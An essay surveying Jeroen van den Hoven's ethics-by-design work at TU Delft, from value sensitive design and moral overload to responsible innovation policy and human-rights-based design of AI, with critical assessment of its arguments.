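# Jeroen van den Hoven's ethics-by-design program and the TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre

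## From computer ethics to ethics in design, 1998 to 2007

Jeroen van den Hoven is a Dutch philosopher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) who works on the ethics of information technology. He argues that engineers should treat moral values such as privacy and fairness as requirements from the start of a system's design, much as they require a bridge to carry a given load. This position is called ethics by design. It differs from older work in computer ethics, a branch of applied philosophy, in which researchers mostly judged systems that were already in use.

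When van den Hoven (1999) wrote about scientists' reliance on the World Wide Web, he was at the Erasmus School of Philosophy in Rotterdam. By 2007 he held a post in the philosophy department at Delft. That year he became founding scientific director of the Dutch technical universities' shared centre for ethics of technology, now 4TU.Ethics, which he led until 2013. According to the World Health Organization's profile *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, he also founded the Dutch Research Council's program on responsible innovation, which he chaired until 2016, and is now scientific director of the TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre, where ethicists and engineers work on AI and other digital technology.

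### Value sensitive design and its sources

Van den Hoven took up value sensitive design (VSD), a method first formulated in the 1990s by Batya Friedman, an American researcher on computing and human values, and others. Designers who follow it identify the human values that a technology will affect and build those values into it. At Delft, the wider family of such approaches is called "design for values". *ICT and Value Sensitive Design* (van den Hoven, 2007), a short chapter that serves as a manifesto for the method, traces VSD to several groups who had worked on neighbouring problems without much of a common plan.

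The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued in 1980 that artefacts can serve political purposes and contain the ideals of their makers. In the mid-1990s Friedman, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and others showed that software easily picks up the biases and arbitrary assumptions of the people who write it, and that those people could also make it respect privacy or the user's autonomy. At about the same time, the legal scholars Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig pointed out that computer code regulates people much as law does. Officials at the Dutch and Canadian data protection offices promoted what they called privacy-enhancing technology for a more practical reason. Lawyers could not check by hand whether every use of personal data obeyed the law, so in the long run software would have to do it.

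Van den Hoven wrote that these lines of work "converged", but they converged more in their subject than in their claims. Winner's point was about power, and Lessig's observation leaves open whether code *ought* to regulate anyone. Only the privacy officials gave a reason to act, arguing that nothing else would keep up with the volume of data.

Van den Hoven's own argument starts from the claim that computers are a *constitutive* technology, meaning that they partly make an activity what it is. People usually call them an enabling technology, one that lets a hospital or a school do its old work faster. But when computers enter health care, education or science, he explained in a later handbook chapter (*The use of normative theories in computer ethics*), the activity itself changes. He added that the makers of such systems write values into them, on purpose or without noticing. If both claims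 hold, a government that promises patients privacy and then buys a system that ignores it has made what he called an "empty promise", because privacy will be absent unless the system's architecture and specifications include it.

He therefore demanded that ethics be "front-loaded". He wanted philosophers to open the black box of engineering while the requirements, standards and protocols were still undecided, and to make an inventory of the choices that remained. He also wanted makers to be able to demonstrate that a system has the moral properties they claim for it, so that others can compare systems on those grounds and justify spending public money on them. The 2007 chapter contains no procedure for any of this. He later worked out how to turn a word like "privacy" into a line in a specification, under the name "moral specifications", and what to do when values conflict, a problem he came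 to treat as "moral overload".

### Wetlands and bridges

His main example comes from mapping. In *GIS, SINKS, FILL, and Disappearing Wetlands*, Jenkins and McCauley (2006), two biologists at the University of Central Florida, looked at the geographic information systems (GIS) that planners use to model rivers. These programs start from a grid of cells, each with a height, and calculate which way water would flow out of each cell. The procedure fails when a cell is lower than all its neighbours, because water that flows in has no way out. The standard software therefore "fills" these depressions, raising them in the model until water can pass.

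The justification for this in the software's documentation was that most depressions are errors in the data, and that natural ones are rare at a cell size of ten metres or more except in glacial or karst (limestone) country. That exception is large, because glaciers once covered about 30% of the earth's land surface. In one Illinois county the two biologists had earlier used depressions in the elevation data to find more than 1,000 former wetlands, averaging 5,000 to 10,000 square metres. Many real depressions are "isolated" wetlands, which seldom or never drain to a river and which shelter species not commonly found elsewhere. A planner who works from the finished map sees ordinary drained land there. Van den Hoven himself suspected that local authorities may welcome the omission, since environmentalists then have nothing to protest against in a contested project.

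The example is a good one, but it does not quite fit the claim that systems bear the moral values of their makers. Jenkins and McCauley supposed that GIS developers had hoped to improve land management. The developers wanted continuous rivers, and modelled streams come out in fragments without the filling step. They built in an assumption about data that was harmless for tracing rivers but became morally significant when other people used the output to decide where to build. The biologists were also describing a danger, and did not trace the loss of any particular wetland to a filled map.

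The stock example of values deliberately built into a design is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, the official who built much of New York's system of parks and highways from the 1920s on, put up about two hundred of them. Winner wrote that Moses chose the height to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who might otherwise have reached Jones Beach. The 2007 chapter cites Winner without mentioning the bridges, but ten years later, in *Designing in Ethics*, van den Hoven presented them as a "paradigm case" of a bad end designed into an artefact. He did not mention the dispute about them.

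That dispute was by then eighteen years old. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two conversations, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other with a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick decades after the event and drawn his own conclusion. Joerges knew of no earlier source. He also reported that rules barred buses and trucks from American parkways almost everywhere, that a railway and ordinary roads already served Long Island, and that higher bridges would have cost much more.

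Historians still disagree about the overpasses. Kenneth Jackson, a leading historian of New York, says Caro is wrong and that cost explains their height. City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* adds that a bus company's 1937 timetable lists daily services from Flushing to Jones Beach. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that Thomas Campanella of Cornell University compared the overpasses with those on other parkways and found Moses's substantially lower. That supports Caro, although Campanella had long doubted the story. He did grant that Moses held bigoted views (Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* carries the opening of his article). A skeptic quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* replies that a present-day bus, about 118 inches high, could not safely pass under the taller bridges either. The Washington Post's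 fact-checker reviewed the evidence in 2021 but did not reach a verdict.

For van den Hoven's purposes, the motive may matter less than Joerges's point about the rule on buses. If buses could not legally use the parkways, taller bridges would not have let bus passengers reach the beach, so the height of the bridges excluded no one. Anyone who claims that an artefact carries a value through its effects needs to compare those effects with the effects of a different design. The wetlands case holds up better under this comparison, because a map that marked the depressions would have given planners information they otherwise lacked.

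In another of the 2007 examples, developers had built a live audio and video link between firefighters and an emergency medicine centre. The equipment worked well in tests, but firefighters and doctors had different priorities and disagreed about what the firefighters should do at the scene. Better code would not have settled that disagreement. Van den Hoven concluded that someone has to analyse such values in advance and write them into protocols. The object of design is therefore a *socio-technical system*, meaning the technology together with the people, rules and organisations that make it work.

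### The design turn

Computer ethics borders on political philosophy once rules and organisations count as things people can design. Van den Hoven placed his program in the history of both moral philosophy and computing. In the early twentieth century, moral philosophers mostly analysed moral language. In the 1960s many of them turned to practical questions such as the Vietnam War and civil rights, and later abortion and euthanasia. He saw a third phase beginning, the "design turn" in applied ethics, in which philosophers also ask what would have to exist for their conclusions to take effect. In his account, computing had also moved closer to ethics. Its early engineers had solutions and looked for problems to apply them to. After many failed projects in the 1980s and 1990s, they began to consult users, but only to get systems accepted. Now human needs and values were starting to drive the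 research itself.

He credits the turn to John Rawls, the Harvard philosopher whose theory of justice sets out principles for a society's basic institutions. Van den Hoven reads those principles as design requirements. Rawls's student Thomas Pogge examined in more detail which institutions would put them into practice, and van den Hoven extended the question to technology. This extension is less straightforward than he presents it. Rawls sought principles that free and equal citizens could all accept for institutions they cannot easily leave. A software company has customers and owners, but nobody asks the people affected by its product to agree to the principles behind it.

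Van den Hoven's treatment of the trolley problem best shows what the turn to design changes in practice. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Engineers tend to reply that this is a stupid piece of infrastructure. Van den Hoven admits that the reply breaks the rules of the thought experiment, but he thinks it is the right one for anybody who wants fewer deaths. Real dilemmas result from hundreds of earlier design decisions, and by the time someone stands at the lever, no fully satisfactory answer is left. Ethicists should therefore look for a third option that spares people the choice. This approach moves the moral question to earlier decisions by different people and, as he concedes, does not help the bystander.

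### Whose duty?

The claim that technology carries values is about effects, and does not by itself establish who is responsible for them. If a routine erases wetlands from maps, the choice of routine matters morally, but it does not follow that the programmer, rather than the vendor or the planning office, should have chosen differently. The 2007 chapter leaves this gap open when it states that if we want our technology to be just and safe, we must see to it that it "inherits our good intentions". This requirement binds only those who want just and safe technology, and "we" does not refer to anyone in particular.

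Jenkins and McCauley closed the gap by adding a premise from professional ethics, that more power in a situation brings more responsibility. GIS programmers understand the filling routine best, so the main responsibility falls on them. But Jenkins and McCauley also noticed that programmers are the least likely to know what others will do with the output. A duty to prevent harm seems to require both power and foresight, and in this case different people have them.

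Van den Hoven began working on a better answer in a 1998 chapter on public officials who depend on information systems. Emma Rooksby summarizes its argument in her critical study, *How to be a responsible slave* (2009). Officials often work in what he called an artificial epistemic niche. They cannot follow what the computers are doing, they must decide quickly and without outside help, and the system may contain errors, so they cannot question it as they would a human expert. Since they also have good reason to think it more reliable than themselves, they cannot rationally refuse to defer to it. Van den Hoven called this condition "epistemic enslavement". Such a person no longer thinks for herself about what to do and cannot fully justify it to others, and he concluded that she is not morally responsible for the accidents that result. In one of his cases, French police officers shot a driver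 dead because a computer had wrongly listed the car as stolen. In an abstract on the same theme, *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he warned that users' "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp".

Van den Hoven argued that officials who may be helpless at the moment of decision are still responsible for what they could have done beforehand. He took from the political philosopher Robert Goodin the idea of a task responsibility, a duty to see to it that something comes about, and of a negative task responsibility, a duty to see to it that no harm is done in the process. He then added *meta-task responsibility*, the duty to see to it that conditions make it possible to do the task, and to do it without harm. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) quotes the two duties that the 1998 chapter derives from this. Users should rely on such a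 system only after inquiring into whether it deserves their reliance, with effort in proportion to the damage a wrong output could do. Designers owe it to users not to make it "impossible for them to live up to their obligations as users".

Rooksby criticized this diagnosis. She argued that everyone depends on experts they cannot check, from physicists to car mechanics, and that "enslavement" adds only time pressure to this ordinary condition. She also argued that people in this position can still exercise judgment. An air traffic controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear may act on the report because the system is usually right, without believing the report. Similarly, the French officers did not have to shoot, even if they could not help believing that the car was stolen.

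Rooksby's objections to the remedy were more fundamental. A person can reasonably answer for her own abilities and plans, but the duty van den Hoven defined also covers everything and everyone she relies on. A clerk cannot find the bugs in a system when even its designers cannot guarantee that it has none, and she cannot assess any expert she hires. Because such systems pass on what people type into them as well as what they compute, a junior employee could become responsible for detecting false information from her superiors. Rooksby concluded that duties covering other people and systems belong first to the organisation as a whole, which should distribute them fairly and effectively and give staff the time, training and complaint channels they need to fulfil them.

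She seems to be right about users, but her argument addresses only one of the two duties, and the other is the one that matters for ethics by design. That duty requires designers not to take away the user's means of judging. It does not require them to foresee every use or to deliver a system free of error, which nobody can do. Jenkins and McCauley had proposed an "assumptions log" that would meet this duty. It accompanies each map and records the number, size and position of every depression the software filled. A programmer can supply this log without ever having heard of the planning office.

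Van den Hoven still does not adequately explain where the designer's duty comes from. He appeals to the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that one ought to act so that, if one ought to do X and ought to do Y, one can do both. Her principle concerns a single person's own obligations. In the handbook chapter, van den Hoven extends it to situations in which "we ourselves and others" cannot do what we ought, and his argument depends almost entirely on the words "and others". They are easy to defend when they mean that nobody should disable another person's conscience. In *Values, Design and Information Technology*, his abstract on front-loading, he did call it perhaps the most important aim of all that users keep "their status as responsible human beings". But the 2007 program's goals go much further, to systems that are fair, safe and private, and a duty not to cripple the user's judgment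 does not establish a duty to build such systems. A system can be open to inspection in every detail and still be unfair. To oblige anyone to build a better one, van den Hoven needed a positive duty to create options that do not yet exist.

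## The duty to innovate and responsible innovation, 2007 to 2016

Van den Hoven argued for a positive duty to innovate by asking what people should do when their obligations conflict. He published the argument in 2012 with his Delft colleagues Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel. Around that time, he also held three posts that gave him a say in research policy.

Van den Hoven was the founding director of 4TU.Ethics, which outlasted his directorship. The centre first brought together ethicists from three technical universities and later added a fourth university.

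Van den Hoven initiated the Dutch Research Council (NWO) program on responsible innovation in 2005, according to TU Delft's *Spreading the Responsible Innovation Approach*. The council wanted ethical and societal aspects to play a part "right from the very start" (NWO, 2016). According to Maastricht University's *NWO call for responsible innovation MVI*, each team had to combine the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences and include a private partner. Grants ranged from €125,000 to €500,000. University of Groningen's *NWO grants two UG projects on Responsible innovation* (2017) reports that nine projects received funding. In one of them, environmental psychologists set out to study what shapes public opinion about gas. This is useful to know, but it concerns how people judge existing options and does not create new ones.

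Van den Hoven's third post was chair of a European Commission expert group, which produced *Options for Strengthening Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013). The group compared four policies, ranging from business as usual to binding law. It preferred voluntary coordination among member states through codes of conduct, standards and public procurement, with some extra research funding. TU Delft credits the report with the Commission's decision to devote about €500 million of Horizon 2020, the EU's research program, to the subject. This may overstate the report's influence, since *The past and future of RRI* (Rip, 2014) quotes a speech from April 2012 in which the EU's research commissioner already promised that Horizon 2020 would highlight responsible research throughout. The group had been working since 2011 and may have influenced that speech, but its report came out later. *The EU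 Promotes Responsible Research and Innovation in Principle*, which draws on more than 150 expert interviews, found that the practice of responsible research in Horizon 2020 fell short of its potential.

### Moral overload

Engineers often have to meet conflicting requirements, such as safety and efficiency, and they usually weigh them and decide which matters more. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel (2012) argued in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* that engineers can sometimes change the situation so that nobody has to choose between them.

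They started from a model by the economist Timur Kuran. A person faces a set X of feasible options, her *opportunity set*, which depends on physical and practical constraints. Each of her values has a threshold that an acceptable option must reach. If vᵢ(x) is how well option x realizes value i, and tᵢ is the threshold for that value, then her *moral opportunity set*, Xₘ, contains every option x in X for which vᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for all her values. When Xₘ is empty, every option she has violates at least one of her values, a condition Kuran called moral overload.

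In an invented example, a city wants cameras in a public square and rates the two available systems from 0 to 10 on security and on privacy, with a threshold of 6 for each. The first system scores 8 on security and 3 on privacy, and the second scores 4 on security and 8 on privacy. Each falls below one threshold, so Xₘ is empty. Adding up the scores would favour the second system by 12 to 11, but the thresholds prevent a high score on one value from making up for a low score on the other. The three authors think that many values can't compensate for each other in this way, since no sum of money makes up for the loss of a dear friend.

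Kuran listed several ways of coping. People can lower a threshold for the occasion and try to make up for it later, avoid the choice, keep the parts of their lives separate so that the values never conflict, or revise the values. The paper accepts some of this, but it quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas always makes the code less demanding. Most of these strategies also leave a duty unfulfilled, even when the choice was justified, which the paper calls the *moral residue*. It describes the resulting regret as useful because it gives people a reason to arrange matters better next time.

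None of the strategies on Kuran's list enlarges X itself. The paper adds one that does, which it calls innovation. If an engineer designs a third camera system that scores 7 on both security and privacy, it passes, and the city can live by both of its values. The paper's own example is a "smart" camera system whose architecture limits the flow of personal data, but it names no product and gives no measurements. Its discussion of precision weapons, which ideally destroy a target without killing civilians, is more careful. It notes that somebody must establish independently whether the weapons do what their makers promise, a check that cameras need too.

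### From regret to duty

Regret explains why the city might want the third system, but it does not show that anyone ought to build it. For that the authors returned to Ruth Marcus's principle, which van den Hoven had used before, and wrote it in the notation of deontic logic, the formal theory of obligation:

O(OA ∧ OB → M(A ∧ B))

A and B stand for statements, here "the square is secure" and "the cameras respect privacy". O means "it is obligatory that", M means "it is possible that", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that it ought to be the case that, if A and B are both obligatory, they are possible together. Without the O at the front, it would mean that obligations never conflict, which is false in the city with two bad cameras. The O makes it an instruction to bring about a world in which they do not conflict.

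A simpler formula, O(OA → MA), has the same force as the longer one. In standard deontic logic, two obligations amount to one obligation to do both, so replacing A with "A ∧ B" gives the longer formula.

Technology enters the argument through M. A task may be impossible with an older technology S and possible with a newer technology T. If people can fulfil an obligation only where T exists, the principle implies that T ought to exist whenever they have that obligation, or O(OA → T). The paper concludes that we should then look for T, and assigns the job to engineers and others who develop technology, as a form of meta-task responsibility. In its most everyday example, a parent's new neighbours are giving a party on a night when there is no babysitter. A baby phone lets the parent both attend and look after the child, and the paper says that if no such device existed, "somebody should invent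 it".

### Where the argument is weak

The meaning of "possible" shifts during the argument. Deontic logic proves Marcus's principle only if M means *logical* possibility, and in that sense the city never had a problem, because a secure square with private passers-by involves no contradiction. The paper openly switches to what is feasible or physically realizable. With this meaning, the formula is no longer a theorem but a moral claim that needs a moral defence, and the paper offers little beyond Marcus's authority and the appeal of the examples. The switch also limits what the duty can require, since no invention will reconcile requirements that are mathematically incompatible, as some measures of fairness are.

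People can satisfy the principle "if A and B are obligatory, both are possible" by making both possible through innovation, or by not taking on one of the obligations. The authors give the example of not making two promises that one cannot keep together. Formally, OA and O(OA → T) do not imply OT, the statement that T ought to exist, without the further premise that A *ought to be* obligatory. This premise is plausible for security and privacy, which a city may not simply drop. It is much less plausible for a client's deadline or a sales target, so the duty to innovate covers fewer of an engineer's conflicts than the paper suggests.

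Van den Hoven's later wording of the principle raises a different difficulty. In *Ethics for the Digital Age*, van den Hoven (2017) argued that if the world at time t1 does not let us satisfy several obligations together, but "we can bring about change by innovation" that will let us satisfy them all at a later time t2, then we have an obligation at t1 to innovate. He added that this duty, unlike ordinary ones, does not imply "can", because nobody can guarantee success. But the condition itself includes the word "can", and if that means we are able to succeed, the duty applies only to people who can fulfil it.

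The conflict disappears if the duty is a duty to *try*. An engineer cannot promise to find a camera that scores 7 and 7, but she can spend three months looking for one. The duty then implies "can" like any other, but it leaves open how much effort a given chance of success justifies. Van den Hoven did not answer this, and in lecture slides from 2021, *Responsible Innovation*, he made the duty broader still. It now applies whenever innovation today will let you satisfy *more* of your obligations tomorrow. He called this the "moral axiom" of responsible innovation. "Axiom" is a fair description, since the logic does not prove the principle, but almost any useful invention would meet the condition, and an engineer who took it literally could never stop working.

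Promoters of new technology already argue similarly. Rip quotes Philip Bond, an American under-secretary of commerce, who said in 2004 that trying to halt progress in nanotechnology would be unethical, given its potential. Rip objects that people who argue this way never ask what makes the promised world better than other possible ones. Van den Hoven's duty is more demanding than Bond's because the new technology has to satisfy the obligations on both sides of a conflict, but the duty applies before anyone knows whether the technology will satisfy them.

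### Objections and replies

"Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload" anticipates the objection that it recommends *technological fixes*, meaning technical solutions to social problems. Its example is world hunger, which arguably has less to do with how much food farmers can grow than with how food, income and land are distributed. The paper concedes the danger and makes a narrower claim instead, that innovation brings moral progress when it improves matters on all relevant values. This excludes a good deal, including the third camera, which ends the city's overload but is less secure than the first camera and less private than the second. The reply also leaves open who decides which values are relevant, which is where a technological fix goes wrong. In 2017 van den Hoven declined to take a stance on the issue.

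He came closer to the critics during the pandemic. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven, 2021) warned against technological "silver bullets" that distract from proven tools such as manual contact tracing and protective equipment. It also criticized false dilemmas, such as "health vs privacy", which make surveillance look like the only way out. Norway, Lithuania and Germany had abandoned apps that collected data centrally. European apps that used minimal Bluetooth data, and used it only to tell people they had been near an infected person, attracted more users. Such an app looks like a counterpart of the third camera. But the app also had to slow infections, and the number of users shows only that people found its privacy acceptable. The paper insisted that obeying privacy law does not make a tool proportionate when there is no evidence that it works.

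New technology also has side effects that make new values relevant. Nuclear power can reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but it leaves waste that later generations must guard for thousands of years. Prenatal diagnosis gives parents a painful choice they previously didn't have. Van den Hoven and colleagues accepted both examples and admitted it is questionable whether developing prenatal diagnosis satisfies their principle at all. For nuclear waste, they pointed to research on new reactors and fuel cycles, in effect responding to the side effects of innovation with more innovation. That may be reasonable case by case, but it means nobody can tell from a single design whether overload has gone down overall.

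A deeper objection came from Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues, who had argued in 2009 that technology changes morality itself, including the standards by which people judge progress. Van den Hoven and his co-authors replied that contraceptives did change sexual morals, but that changes in *fundamental* values are the exception, so current values can usually serve as the measure. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, a later overview, separates changes in what people believe to be right from changes in what is right. A change in belief is enough to cause trouble. If residents get used to the cameras and come to regard a privacy score of 3 as sufficient, the original system passes and the city's overload disappears, although nobody has built anything better. Hansson had warned about escaping overload by lowering thresholds in this way, but here the threshold falls without anyone deciding to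 lower it.

Some philosophers worry that technology could make morality too easy. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, Frank (2019) imagined a "moral Shangri-La" in which drugs, nudges and smart surroundings lead people to do the right thing with little effort. She rejected the idea that moral progress requires struggle, although guilt and inner conflict can prompt reflection and van den Hoven's own theory relies on regret to drive invention. For instance, a doctor who no longer has to think about routine courtesies has more attention for the hard question of whether a patient with mild dementia may refuse treatment. Frank left open whether struggle has value of its own. Followers of Aristotle could object that virtue requires knowing what one is doing and choosing it for its own sake, and followers of Kant could object that an act has moral worth only when it comes from duty.

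These objections apply mainly to technology that works on a person's motives. The baby phone only removes an obstacle, without changing the parent's motives. Regret can still be a useful signal. Frank cites research on nurses whose institutions prevent them from doing what they think right. Some burn out or go numb, and others become whistleblowers. A device that only relieved their distress would leave the institution unchanged.

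### The smart meter and the patient record

Van den Hoven's main evidence that responsible innovation matters in practice is two Dutch failures he describes in *Ethics for the Digital Age*. The Dutch government wanted a smart electricity meter in every home, to make the grid more efficient and help meet the EU's 2020 carbon dioxide targets. The meter could record consumption every seven seconds and send the data to the electricity companies. With some effort, an analyst could work out which film a household had watched that evening. Privacy groups called it a spying device, and the upper house of parliament rejected the plan on data protection grounds. The upper house also rejected a national system of electronic patient records over privacy and security concerns, after ten years of preparation and an estimated investment of €300 million.

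He concluded that if the engineers had built privacy into every level of these systems from the start, the problems "would probably not have arisen". The cases show that neglecting privacy had serious consequences, but not that early attention to it would have prevented them, because neither case can be compared with a similar project in which engineers addressed privacy from the start and parliament approved the result. Opponents might have objected to any compulsory meter or national database of medical records.

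The best support for his conclusion comes from two methods he cites for private metering, one of which uses encryption that allows calculations on data without revealing them. But both date from 2011, and the upper house had turned down the meter by 2009. The engineers could have chosen less frequent readings without any new invention, though coarser data might have been less useful for predicting peaks in demand. Van den Hoven does not say how much detail the grid needed, so readers cannot tell whether a meter that passed both thresholds was available in time.

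### Two ideas of responsible innovation

Van den Hoven based his definition of responsible innovation on this duty. He defined it as an activity or process that may lead to previously unknown designs which, once implemented, "expand the set of relevant feasible options regarding solving a set of moral problems". The designs can be physical, conceptual or institutional, so a new legal procedure counts as much as a new camera. In Kuran's terms, such innovation enlarges X to help solve a moral problem.

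The definition is less precise than the argument behind it, because a larger X can still contain nothing that passes every threshold. Prenatal diagnosis gave parents more options but also a new dilemma. The 2021 slides are more precise because they refer to an expansion of the set of *obligations* that people can satisfy at the same time.

Van den Hoven's own expert group had defined responsible research and innovation differently. In the European Commission report, the group described it as an approach that allows all stakeholders, early on, to learn about the consequences and the options, evaluate them by societal needs and moral values, and use the results as design requirements. In 2017 Van den Hoven kept these three conditions as part of what makes an innovator responsible, but he no longer wrote of "all stakeholders", and his summary definition does not require anyone to participate.

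Rip treats participation as central to responsible research and innovation, which he describes as a social innovation that changes who is responsible for what. Developers can no longer leave the effects of their work to government agencies, and the public has a say while a technology is still being developed. *Responsible research and innovation* likewise lists the public's role in setting research agendas among the concerns behind the idea, but acknowledges that the idea's definition and practice lack clarity. Rip also sees risks in focusing on process. Developers who consulted people early may claim that nobody can blame them for what happens later, and the groups they invite may have neither the time nor the wish to take part.

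The patient record supports this worry, because it failed over privacy even though its ten years of preparation included consulting stakeholders. Van den Hoven's definition directs attention to the design, where such a failure has to be corrected, but it cannot settle how much privacy is enough. The third camera meets a privacy threshold of 6 but not one of 8, and engineers have no special authority to choose between the two. The people who cross the square have a better claim to choose, and the city will have to ask them.

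## AI governance as a design problem, from 2017

After a city has asked its residents how much privacy they want in a public square, someone still has to build cameras that provide it. By 2017, van den Hoven thought the usual ways of ensuring this were failing. In "Ethics for the Digital Age", he argued that law arrives too late, with data protection lawyers always trying to catch up with the latest sensors and methods of data analysis, and that codes of conduct for IT professionals are too weak. He proposed writing values into the design requirements, and called the most concrete of these requirements "moral specs", or moral specifications.

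One of his cautionary examples was Google Glass, internet-connected glasses that Google tested in 2014 and gave up in 2015. Google had promised not to offer face recognition on the device, but people also objected that a wearer could photograph them unnoticed, which the promise didn't address.

### From a value to a specification

The *values hierarchy*, a diagram that van den Hoven took from his colleague Ibo van de Poel, is used to turn a value into a specification. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) explain it in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, using privacy as an example. The value is at the top, and the norms below it are the properties a technology should have to support that value. The people affected might decide that in their case privacy means informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Each norm then leads to a requirement that engineers can implement.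 Consent becomes an opt-in that needs explicit permission, and confidentiality becomes a particular kind of encryption.

The lower levels do not follow logically from the higher ones. A person may care about privacy and still deny that it includes a right to erasure. Each element exists "for the sake of" the one above it, which can mean that it serves as a means to that element, contributes to it, makes it possible or removes an obstacle to it. The diagram helps people find disagreements, though it does not settle them. Someone who objects to the right to erasure can point to the line linking it to privacy and ask which of these relations is supposed to hold.

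Suppose a city uses a model to flag benefit applications that probably contain a mistake. Officials check the flagged applications by hand, which delays payment. The city starts from the value of equality. After talking to applicants, it adopts the norm that people who filled in the form correctly should run the same risk of a needless check, whatever their first language. Its engineers turn this norm into a requirement that the share of correct applications the model flags differ by at most two percentage points between language groups. To measure this, officials have to fully check a random sample of applications, including some the model did not flag. A tester can then determine whether the model fails the requirement. The value of equality does not by itself determine that the city should compare language groups or set the limit at two points.

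The method asks people to make such choices early, so it faces the *Collingridge dilemma*. At the start of a project, designers can still change almost anything but know little about the effects. By the time they know the effects, they can change much less. In 2017 van den Hoven described the dilemma but did not offer a solution.

Van den Hoven returned to the subject in a chapter with his Delft colleagues Stefan Buijsman and Michael Klenk for a Cambridge handbook on the law, ethics and policy of AI, which Delft Design for Values (2025) announced in March of that year. The three philosophers divide the work into identifying values, embedding them in a system, and assessing the system once people use it. They advise designers to make systems adaptable and keep checking them. One of their examples is Uber, whose software raised fares whenever demand rose. During an emergency in 2014, this meant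 that only richer people could still afford to get away. Uber later added a control room from which an operator can switch the pricing off. This made the mistake easier to correct, but Uber learned of it only after it had affected passengers.

### Human rights and human control

Aizenberg and van den Hoven apply the hierarchy to AI by taking its top levels from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. They put human dignity first, then freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life, and then privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and safety. Because dignity is hard to define, they follow the philosopher Moshe Halbertal and ask how people violate it. They can do so by humiliating someone, using her merely as a means, or treating what she has to offer as superfluous. A job applicant may be humiliated when an opaque model scores her as unsuitable, because she loses her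 say in how others see her.

From there, the answers depend on the context, and the design team must find them with the people affected. The team uses three kinds of investigation taken from value sensitive design. In conceptual work, it identifies the stakeholders and values. In empirical work, it asks people about their experience through interviews, surveys or imagined scenarios. In technical work, it builds and tests solutions. The team repeats these steps because a prototype can reveal a conflict that nobody mentioned in an interview.

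The team should also ask whether to automate the task at all. For example, a university might want software to plan students' courses. The *goal* of course advice is a plan that fits a student's grades and specialization, which software may be able to produce. But the *practice* of advising also lets a counsellor calm an anxious student or draw out an interest she did not know she had. Aizenberg and van den Hoven conclude that an organization should not use AI in a setting where no design meets the important requirements, just as nobody may open a bridge that fails its safety standards.

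The paper leaves open who chooses the stakeholders, how to tell whether they agree, and whether an outside body should certify the process. These are serious gaps in a method that relies on stakeholders for most of its content. The paper is a roadmap and leaves the case studies for later.

Van den Hoven and his colleague Filippo Santoni de Sio had already tried to make another vague demand precise, the call for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Critics of these weapons made it because they feared a "responsibility gap", in which nobody would be responsible for the harm the weapons cause. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) noted that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what such control meant. Putting a person in the loop is not enough because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*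 points out, that person may have to supervise a system that works far faster, and on a far larger scale, than any human can follow.

The two philosophers derived two conditions for meaningful human control from "guidance control", a concept from the debate about free will. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains how this differs from the engineer's usual idea of control. The car's behaviour must change with the reasons and goals of the people in charge, which a hand on the steering wheel does not guarantee. The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does. The officials in van den Hoven's 1998 chapter, who had to defer to computers they could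 not follow, lacked this understanding.

These conditions give designers more to work with than the slogan did. But before anyone can build a weapon or a car that tracks moral reasons, somebody has to decide whose reasons it should track. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision support software, similarly says that people must settle which norms and values the system should follow before they can apply the condition.

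### Law and European values

In TU Delft's *Developing and maintaining values in a digital society* (2022), van den Hoven complained that people hear "AI" and think of algorithms, when the algorithm is "only a very small part of a large socio-technical system". He said that whether an organization pays its guards well matters as much for security as the algorithm does. The handbook chapter illustrates what this means for design with an insurer in New Zealand that automatically pays every claim its model approves and sends every possible rejection to an employee. Almost 95% of claims go through nearly at once, and anyone who is turned down gets reasons from a person who is accountable for them. This works because fraud is rare and a wrong payment costs little, so a hospital could not handle diagnoses the same way.

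Laws are part of the socio-technical system too, and although van den Hoven complains that they are slow, he does not want design to replace them. In the 2022 interview he said that responsible innovation with AI includes complying with legislation. The law can also supply norms for the hierarchy. Article 8 of the Charter, for instance, allows organizations to process personal data only with consent or on another legitimate basis in law, and lets people see and correct their data. A designer has to turn these rules into screens and access rights. Aizenberg and van den Hoven add that stakeholders may ask for more than the law requires. Once a system is in use, auditors can measure it against the specifications, which helps with the continuous monitoring that the EU's AI Act calls for. Van den Hoven said that the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, are not enough without engineers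 who understand the context they work in.

But only the law can compel a company that has no interest in this. Van den Hoven said that firms in Silicon Valley look after shareholder value "except if politicians decide otherwise". Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, reported that ethics by design was not yet common practice in industry.

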